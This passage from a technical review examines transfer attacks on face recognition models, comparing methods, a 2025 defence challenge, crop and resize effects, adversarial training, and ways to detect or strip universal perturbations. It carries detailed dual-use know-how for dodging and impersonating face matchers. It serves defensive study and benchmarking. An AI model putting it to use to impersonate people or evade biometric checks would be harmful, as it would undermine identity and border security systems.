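A surrogate that resists attacks does not necessarily produce perturbations that transfer well. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended object classifiers by their resistance to a direct attack and took one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking. For nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's resistance and the transfer of its perturbations was between −0.5 and 0.5. The more resistant surrogates had no consistent advantage, although ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Those classifiers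 had fixed defences, whereas the feature changes respond to the current perturbation at every step.

### Diverse Parameters Augmentation

In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined these feature changes with further training of the surrogate. Published face models usually come without the last layer used in training, so the researchers had to train a new one anyway. Their method, Diverse Parameters Augmentation, has two stages.

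The first stage trains two copies of the surrogate on a large face dataset. One starts from the published weights with a random last layer, and the other starts from entirely random weights. Each copy is saved at regular intervals during 35 passes through the data. By the published selection rule, this produces 17 models: the original and eight from each run. A half-trained network relies on somewhat different features from a finished one, and a network trained from random weights may learn entirely different features.

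In the second stage, the attack adds the opposing feature changes to all the models, averages their losses, and steps along the sign of the gradient. It runs for 200 iterations with ε = 10. The table gives impersonation success on LFW with MobileFace as the surrogate.

| Models used in the attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace alone | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| Original and the final model of each run | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% |
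| All saved models (first stage) | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| All saved models, second stage added | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

Both stages helped on every target. The table doesn't prove that half-trained models are especially useful, though, because the third row also uses more models than the second (17 rather than three). A comparison in the paper's supplement has the same problem, since adding the run with random starting weights to the fine-tuned run improved transfer but also increased the number of models.

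The large gain from the second stage may have little to do with hard models. If success on MobileFace is 100%, the stage raised the average over all four models from about 74% to 89%. The supplement compares the full method with a version that leaves the feature maps unchanged, on a graph whose axis is labelled only from 88.4% to 89.0%, which suggests a gap of around one point or less. Most of the 15-point gain would then come from something else in the second stage. A likely candidate is the random image transformation in its loss formula, which had a large effect in Zhong and Deng's experiments.

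The next table compares Diverse Parameters Augmentation with DFANet, which Zhou, Yin and colleagues also ran for 200 iterations. Each cell gives DFANet's success rate, then the other method's.

| Surrogate | On IR152 | On IRSE50 | On FaceNet | On MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | – | 50.7% / 99.4% | 15.5% / 90.3% | 12.5% / 96.4% |
| IRSE50 | 44.3% / 74.4% | – | 26.7% / 89.8% | 96.9% / 98.3% |
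| FaceNet | 12.1% / 42.6% | 22.2% / 65.0% | – | 11.7% / 56.9% |
| MobileFace | 7.0% / 67.7% | 86.4% / 98.2% | 11.9% / 90.8% | – |

FaceNet was the weakest surrogate, with success rates of 42.6% to 65.0%. It did better against six other models trained with various losses, succeeding in 77.1% to 89.3% of cases. The new perturbations scored the same as those of the plain iterative attack on a measure of visual difference, so the improvement did not come from more visible noise.

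It did involve much more training. The model with random starting weights is a separately trained network with the surrogate's architecture, much like the six ResNets in ReFace. DFANet used only the published surrogate.

LGV, a competing method, retrains its surrogate, but only from the published weights. It scored 4.8% on IR152, 19.6% on IRSE50 and 15.7% on FaceNet. On IRSE50, it did far worse than MobileFace alone. Zhou, Yin and colleagues attribute this to LGV using one randomly chosen model per iteration and not varying its starting weights. The first explanation seems incomplete, because DFANet also uses one random network per iteration and still beat the plain attack in the same tests.

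### Attention-aggregated Attack

Li and Shao's attack gets its variety from the perturbed images instead, without retraining the surrogate or masking its features. As an attack disrupts the features that the surrogate relies on most, the surrogate's attention moves to others. In the eyes-and-mouth example, it moves to the mouth after seven steps. Attention-aggregated Attack records these shifts and then starts again:

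1. Run an ordinary momentum attack. At each perturbed image, record the surrogate's attention on one middle layer.
2. Add the recorded maps into a single map I, which gives every feature a fixed weight.
3. Return to the clean image and run a second momentum attack on the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in I.

In the example, I includes both the eyes and the mouth, so the second attack lowers both from its first step. After ten steps, the surrogate's score is 0.40 and the target's is 0.10. The two weights are unequal, but taking the sign moves both features by the same amount. In a real network, however, the weights come from earlier images and may fit the current one poorly.

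Li and Shao argue that the momentum attack cannot keep attacking all the important features, because the ones it attacks at one step may be missing from the next gradient. That overstates the difference, because momentum retains the earlier gradients. In the example, momentum of 1.0 would bring both scores to 0.45. Their method uses all the recorded features from the start, which is an advantage, but it requires running a second attack.

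The test used 3,000 pairs from LFW, with a budget of 8/255, ten iterations, a step size of 1.2/255 and momentum of 1.0. The table covers four models that differ in both architecture and training loss. Each cell gives the success rate for dodging, then for impersonation.

| Surrogate | On FaceNet | On SphereFace | On CosFace | On ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | – | 78.2% / 51.0% | 69.9% / 45.9% | 53.2% / 31.9% |
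| SphereFace | 67.2% / 30.9% | – | 98.5% / 83.6% | 66.6% / 51.5% |
| CosFace | 68.6% / 33.8% | 97.9% / 77.9% | – | 71.5% / 55.5% |
| ArcFace | 69.1% / 34.6% | 86.5% / 71.9% | 83.9% / 67.8% | – |

On average, these rates are 5.7 points higher than the momentum attack's for dodging and 4.8 points higher for impersonation. The method also beat an attack from the RobFR benchmark that covers random parts of the face at each iteration. But the success rate for impersonation against FaceNet never exceeded 35% without random image transformations, and adding them raised it only to between 35.6% and 37.4%.

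Attacks transferred much better among four models that shared an architecture and differed only in training loss. There, dodging succeeded in at least 95.9% of cases and impersonation in 60.0% to 99.7%. The momentum attack did slightly better in three of these comparisons, where success rates were all near 100%.

Li and Shao also ran both attacks with a budget of 4 pixel levels, on MobileFace alone and on three separately trained surrogates together, so varying one surrogate can be compared directly with adding more trained models. Each cell again lists the dodging result, then the impersonation result, on two models that were not used to compute the perturbation.

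| Attack and surrogates | On MobileNet-V2 | On ShuffleNet-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum, one surrogate | 40.4% / 38.0% | 44.2% / 70.5% |
| Attention-aggregated, one surrogate | 45.6% / 42.2% | 50.1% / 74.4% |
| Momentum, three surrogates | 57.2% / 57.1% | 58.1% / 77.6% |
| Attention-aggregated, three surrogates | 62.6% / 62.7% | 63.0% / 80.8% |

Adding two surrogates helped more than aggregating attention on a single surrogate, and aggregation still added 3 to 6 points when there were three surrogates. With image transformations, brightness scaling and gradient smoothing added, the attack that used MobileFace as its only surrogate roughly matched or beat the simple momentum attack on three. Those additions would probably have improved the three-surrogate attack too.

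### Why published success rates don't line up

It is tempting to rank these methods by their highest success rates, but their main tests had little in common.

| Setting | DFANet | Diverse Parameters Augmentation | Attention-aggregated Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 10,000 from two celebrity datasets | 1,000 from LFW | 3,000 from LFW |
| Goal | impersonation | impersonation | dodging and impersonation |
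| Budget, in pixel levels | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Iterations | 1,500 | 200 | 10 |
| False-accept rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | not given |

Changing the perturbation budget alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. With MobileFace as the surrogate, the attention-aggregated attack dodged a ResNet-50 model in 93.4% of cases with a budget of 8, and in 36.7% with a budget of 4. A direct comparison is also impossible because the match threshold is missing.

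Research on object classifiers has similar problems. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and finds that the field lacks common test criteria. It reruns attacks on the same 1,000 images, with a ResNet-50 surrogate by default, a budget of 16/255, and ten iterations for attacks that only need to cause a wrong label. Most attacks that don't replace the update rule also use the same momentum method as their base. Without a shared base, a new technique paired with momentum can seem better than an older one tested without it.

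Under these conditions, some published methods did no better than older baselines. The momentum attack fooled the unseen Inception-v3 network on 37.4% of images, while four later variants of the gradient step scored between 24.6% and 36.7%. Another variant, GRA, reached 81.9%, so attacks still differed widely under the shared setup. The choice of target mattered just as much. The same momentum perturbations fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, on 57.9% of images and the transformer ViT on 14.5%.

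Many attack methods now apply random resizing by default. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) varied only how often an attack used resizing and found that it improved transfer from ordinary surrogates but often reduced transfer from surrogates trained to resist attacks. In many of those cases, the attack did better with no resizing. Comparing surrogates under identical settings, with resizing always on, can therefore underrate those trained to resist attacks.

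DFANet's results depend heavily on the models. Without momentum or transformations, it averaged 48.1% in Zhong and Deng's tests across different architectures. In the tests by Zhou, Yin and colleagues it averaged 33.2%, with the same budget and false-accept rate but only 200 iterations. Zhou, Ling and colleagues ran it for 1,500 iterations on the same four models and it averaged 29.8%, so the shorter run doesn't explain the lower figure. The remaining differences from Zhong and Deng's tests are the networks, the photographs and possibly the drop rates, and no published run separates their effects.

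## Shared perturbations against defended systems

The transfer results so far come from recognition models that process whatever image they receive. A deployed system may also filter photographs, reject those that look tampered with, or use a model trained on perturbed faces. Even a system with no defences crops and resizes faces in its own way, which can weaken a perturbation by accident.

### The 2025 challenge

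A competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics tested several defences on the same images. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers used one surrogate, an openly available ArcFace model, and tested the perturbed images on the entrants' own models. In the detection track, entrants had to tell perturbed photographs from clean ones. In the resilience track, their models had to match faces correctly despite the perturbations.

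For training, entrants received photographs from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild, perturbed by ten attacks:

- Five take repeated gradient sign steps. They are the plain iterative method, the momentum method, and variants that randomly resize the image (DI²-FGSM), smooth the gradient (TI-FGSM) or concentrate the noise in patches (PI-FGSM).
- Carlini–Wagner and L-BFGS solve an optimisation problem to find a small perturbation that causes an error.
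- DeepFool moves the image step by step to the nearest decision boundary.
- JSMA changes only the pixels that most affect the output.
- An evolutionary method searches by trial and error, without gradients.

The private test used four attacks: SI-FGSM, PI-FGSM, Grid Occlusion and Most Significant Bit. SI-FGSM combines gradients from several scaled copies of the image. Grid Occlusion draws black lines over the face. The Most Significant Bit attack corrupts the leading bit of pixel values, and flipping that bit changes a value by 128 levels. The organisers describe the test attacks as unseen, but only three were new to the entrants, because PI-FGSM was also on the training list.

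The test set had 11,000 clean matching pairs and 100,000 non-matching pairs of good-quality, visa-style photographs. The organisers added 44,000 dodging attacks, which they call evasion, and 220,000 impersonation attacks. The dodging attacks used all four methods, but the impersonation attacks used only SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. Only these two methods test transfer from the ArcFace surrogate, since the grid and the corrupted bits don't depend on any model.

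### Detection and false alarms

The table gives the results of the detection track. The last column shows the probability that the detector rates a random perturbed photograph as more suspicious than a random clean one.

| Entry | Perturbed photographs missed | Clean photographs rejected | Ranking probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
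| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

The winning entry, BioLab-0, is a small convolutional network that learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately. It adds up its scores for the ten attacks to decide whether a photograph is perturbed. Team-Roma fed a ResNet several versions of each photograph at once, including greyscale and JPEG-compressed copies.

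Which of these detectors is better depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of 100,000 photographs are perturbed, BioLab-0 would catch nearly all of the perturbed ones but also reject about 3,470 clean ones. Team-Roma's detector would catch about 91 and reject about 430 clean ones.

The best detectors recognised the gradient and bit attacks almost perfectly. The gradient attacks were a fairly mild test, because PI-FGSM was in the training data and SI-FGSM is closely related to the training attacks. On Grid Occlusion, which was harder, Team-Roma's ranking probability fell to 0.773, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93.

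### Matching faces under attack

In the resilience track, Team-Roma used a FaceNet model and blurred each photograph before recognition. The Gradient Ascent team restored photographs with a transformer network, then passed them to a recognition model called IR-SE50. SaeidUCC used adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data.

The first row below gives the equal error rate on clean photographs, which is the error rate at the threshold where wrong matches and wrong rejections are equally common. The other rows give the attack's success rate. Gradient Ascent submitted a second, very similar entry.

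| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent-0 | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs, equal error rate | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Grid Occlusion, dodging | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Most Significant Bit, dodging | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |

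The two gradient-free attacks were the most effective against every entry. Of the transferred attacks, PI-FGSM was more effective than SI-FGSM against the two stronger entries, even though only PI-FGSM was in the training data.

Tremoço and colleagues credit much of Team-Roma's win to the blur. But the published results don't include a run of the same network without the blur. The network had also been pretrained on CASIA-WebFace and was by far the most accurate on clean faces. The blur was less useful against PI-FGSM. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it cancels changes that alternate from pixel to pixel but keeps changes that are the same across a patch.

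SaeidUCC's result is weak evidence about adversarial training in general, because the model was inaccurate even without an attack. SI-FGSM dodging raised its equal error rate only from 39.2% to 39.8%, but guessing would give 50%. The attack success rates of 41% to 47% against it must therefore include many errors that the model would have made anyway.

The organisers conclude that impersonation is harder than dodging for every team. That is true of the Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent entries, but against SaeidUCC both gradient attacks succeeded slightly more often at impersonation than at dodging.

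The gradient attacks compute a new perturbation for each photograph, and they used a single surrogate model. The results therefore don't show whether one perturbation shared across many faces, or one built from several models, would work against the same defences. Tong and colleagues test individual and universal attacks separately in FACESEC, and a future challenge could do the same.

### When attacker and target crop differently

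In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) varied how photographs were preprocessed before reaching the model. They computed and tested the perturbations on the same ArcFace model, so any loss in effectiveness came from preprocessing. The organisers of the challenge instead varied the attacks and the models.

The study used 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 people and tested three attacks: the momentum method, LowKey, and TIP-IM, which also moves the face's embedding towards those of other people. Each attack computed a separate perturbation for each photograph. One experiment compared seven face detectors, which determine the crop, and another compared four ways of resizing the crop. The study set each system's match threshold to accept 5% of pairs of photographs of different people.

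The table gives LowKey's dodging success for four of the detectors. Rows show the detector used to compute the perturbation, and columns show the target's detector.

| Attacker's detector | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 48% |
| RetinaFace | 100% | 64% | 95% | 100% |

All three attacks succeeded in at least 99% of cases when the perturbations were computed and tested with the same detector. The lowest success rate in the full comparison was 22%, for LowKey perturbations computed with MediaPipe or CenterFace crops and tested with OpenCV crops. Perturbations transferred almost perfectly between MTCNN and RetinaFace, which crop faces in similar ways.

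Success rates alone do not capture all of the loss in attack strength. When the attacker used MTCNN, the average similarity between the original photograph and its perturbed version was −0.58 if the target also used MTCNN and 0.56 if it used Dlib. Dodging still succeeded in 96% of cases with Dlib but in only 66% with OpenCV, even though the average similarity with OpenCV was lower, at 0.39. The Dlib system must therefore have had a much higher match threshold.

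The resizing method usually made little difference, which Croft and colleagues treat as a general result, but their table has one large exception. The momentum attack barely changed the embedding when the attacker used nearest-neighbour resizing, with similarities of 0.87 to 0.99. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies only one source pixel for each output pixel, so the gradient is zero at most source pixels and the attack leaves them unchanged. LowKey's blur and TIP-IM's random transformations spread the changes to more pixels, which may be why those attacks still worked. The zero gradients do not explain why the momentum attack also failed when the target used nearest-neighbour resizing.

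The perturbation can also move the crop. When the researchers reran the MTCNN detector on the perturbed photographs, the new and old crops shared about 93% of their combined area. This small shift raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30, so an attacker who knows both the model and the detector can still lose much of the effect.

### Why a small shift weakens a fixed pattern

A different crop slightly changes the face's position and scale in the network's input. Resizing then mixes neighbouring pixels in new proportions, which can cancel fine noise. Croft and colleagues also found that the image regions most important to ArcFace changed with the crop.

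Another problem with a pattern shared across faces is that its pixels have fixed positions. If the next face sits one pixel to the side, each change lands on a different part of the face.

An example shows why fine patterns lose more of their effect. For a face with gradients of (3, −2, 2, −3) at four neighbouring pixels, the best pattern alternates, (1, −1, 1, −1). For another face with gradients of (3, 2, −2, −3), the best pattern is coarser, (1, 1, −1, −1). Both patterns repeat beyond these four pixels. The table shows the gain as each pattern shifts to the right while the gradients stay fixed. A half-pixel shift replaces each pattern value with the average of two neighbours.

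| Shift | Gain of the fine pattern | Gain of the coarse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Half a pixel | 0 | 5 |
| One pixel | −10 | 0 |

A half-pixel shift eliminates the fine pattern's effect, and a one-pixel shift makes the pattern work against the attacker. In the study by Parlayıcı and colleagues, a half-pixel shift weakened a real dodging attack to a similar degree.

The attacker can prepare for different crops by optimizing one perturbation across them. Croft and colleagues averaged the attack loss over nine versions of each photograph, five with crops from different detectors and four with random resizing. This raised the success rate of MTCNN-based LowKey perturbations against the OpenCV system from 66% to 90%. When the attacker and the system both used MTCNN, the attack still succeeded every time, but the average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.17. Interference between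 crops therefore weakens the attack on the known system, as interference between models does. The random crops came from the same software library as the test detectors, so the success rate may be lower than 90% against an unfamiliar detector.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer computes perturbations during training and teaches the network to give the right answer despite them. In their survey, Kilany and Mahfouz report that this has made ArcFace and CosFace models more robust but has often lowered their accuracy on clean faces, because it distorts the embedding space. One remedy, TRADES, adds a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed versions of an image. The penalty's weight sets the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. They also warn that training against one attack leaves a model exposed to others.

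A fixed pattern δ should be easier to train against than perturbations in general. To resist every small perturbation, the network has to make the sum of its absolute gradients, ‖g‖₁, small, whereas for one known pattern it only has to make g·δ small on each face and can keep large gradients in other directions. The retrained recogniser that overcame Fawkes and LowKey is consistent with this, since the defender had the tools that produced the cloaks. An attacker who can compute a new pattern against the retrained model, or a similar one, would regain some of the advantage.

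### Input transformation and detection

An input transformation changes every photograph before recognition to try to destroy any perturbation. The RobFR benchmark by Yang and colleagues includes three: JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels.

Rounding pixel values to fewer bits makes a perturbation noisier, but a coarse pattern that moves whole regions in one direction would largely survive. With 3 bits per value, each level covers a band of 32 original levels. If a perturbation raises every pixel by 8, about three quarters of the pixels stay in the same band and the rest jump by 32, so the average change is still about 8.

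Attackers can also build the transformation into the attack. LowKey measures the embedding distance with and without a Gaussian blur, and DI²-FGSM resizes and pads the image at random. The challenge tested Team-Roma's blur against perturbations that didn't account for it, so the results may not hold against an attacker who expects a blur.

Detection methods reject suspicious photographs without changing the recognition model. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, earlier detectors worked on faces only in restricted settings, with a small, fixed set of people, and attackers can bypass many detection schemes. FaceGuard combines detection with purification. It removes the perturbation only from photographs it flags, to avoid changing clean photographs unnecessarily.

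The value of detecting a perturbation depends on what the attacker wants. At a border gate, rejecting a perturbed photograph stops an impersonation. A person using a cloak only wants to avoid identification, so they succeed even if a face search detects the cloak and rejects the photograph. To defeat the cloak, the service has to recover the person's identity.

### Does repetition give the pattern away?

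A defender who sees many photographs with the same perturbation can look for what they have in common. Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, using a pattern shared across faces and models. They computed the pattern by adding up the losses over 200 photographs and three small networks, each trained to recognise the same ten celebrities. The pattern is plainly visible, unlike the faint cloaks discussed earlier.

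The test used more than 1,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. A commercial recognition service correctly identified 87% of the clean faces but fewer than 6% of the perturbed ones when the perturbation was weak enough that people could still recognise the faces.

The researchers then removed much of the pattern without knowing it in advance. They took the median value of each pixel over a set of perturbed photographs, inverted the result and blended it with each photograph. If x is a pixel's original value, δ the shared change and m the usual value of that pixel, the median is about m + δ. With equal weights, the blend is

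½(x + δ) + ½(255 − m − δ) = ½(x − m) + 127.5.

The shared change cancels, leaving a fainter image of how this face differs from a typical one. The cancellation is only approximate because the method of Rajabi and colleagues does not simply add δ to the pixels. With nearly equal weights, ten perturbed photographs were enough to raise the service's recognition rate to 70%, and five raised it to about 60%.

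Detecting a fainter pattern by averaging would take more photographs. If a pixel's value varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 50 levels, its average is uncertain by about 16 levels over ten photographs and about 3.5 levels over 200. A change of 8 levels would be hidden in the first average but could show in the second.

Person-specific cloaks are also difficult for the defender to remove because all the photographs show the same person, so their median contains that person's usual face as well as the cloak. Subtracting the median would remove some of the information needed to identify them. The defender would first have to separate the cloak from the face, perhaps by keeping only the fine detail in the median.

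While those experiments concern removal, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2018) tested detection in *Are image-agnostic universal adversarial perturbations for face recognition difficult to detect?* They used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which images vary, to describe each photograph with a few numbers. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then separated perturbed photographs from clean ones. They found that this simple method detected universal perturbations well enough across several face databases and networks that a complex one was not needed.

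This shows that universal perturbations on faces can be easy to detect, but not that repetition makes them so. The challenge's best detectors also caught nearly all perturbations from methods that make a new one for each photograph. To isolate the effect of repetition, a test would need to compare shared and individual perturbations of equal strength, using detectors never exposed to the shared pattern. A detector that examines one photograph at a time can benefit from repetition only if it already has some information about the pattern.

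Rajabi and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different perturbation for each photograph. Their method uses a secret key to shuffle blocks from a few ordinary pictures, then lays the result over the photograph as a transparent layer. The median trick does not work on these perturbations, and neither blurring nor three other filters significantly improved recognition. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that several independent universal patterns might also resist estimation, but leave this as an open problem.

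### Choosing surrogates for a defensive test

A defender who wants to know how well attacks transfer to their model has to guess which surrogates attackers will use. The challenge used only one surrogate. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible and that a defender should test some that resemble the model and some that don't.

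The defender measures how closely two models resemble each other using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The defender shows both models the same images and records, in a table for each model, how similar its internal responses are for every pair of images. CKA compares the two tables and gives a score from 0 to 1. The score is high if, for example, both models respond similarly to photographs A and B but differently to C. This works even when the individual numbers in the two models' embeddings do not correspond.

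Cox and Bunzel propose at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, with at least one from each of two groups:

- similar models, with a CKA score of about 0.55 or higher;
- dissimilar models, with a score of about 0.35 or lower.

They chose these values because most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, with a median of about 0.45. Similar surrogates should produce the perturbations most likely to transfer, while dissimilar ones may reveal weaknesses that the similar ones miss. A regression on the results would then estimate the overall risk.

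The paper is a proposal without experiments, and its thresholds don't come from face recognition models. These models may resemble one another more than general image classifiers do, so a defender would first have to measure their range of similarity. The score also describes only the surrogate and not the attack method, but an attack that varies its surrogate at every step can transfer much better than a plain attack on the same surrogate.

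For shared perturbations, testing each surrogate separately would not be enough, because joint training can make an attack much stronger, as it did in ReFace. A defender could therefore compute one pattern on the similar group, one on the dissimilar group and one on both, then test all three on new faces with the deployed system's detector and crop.
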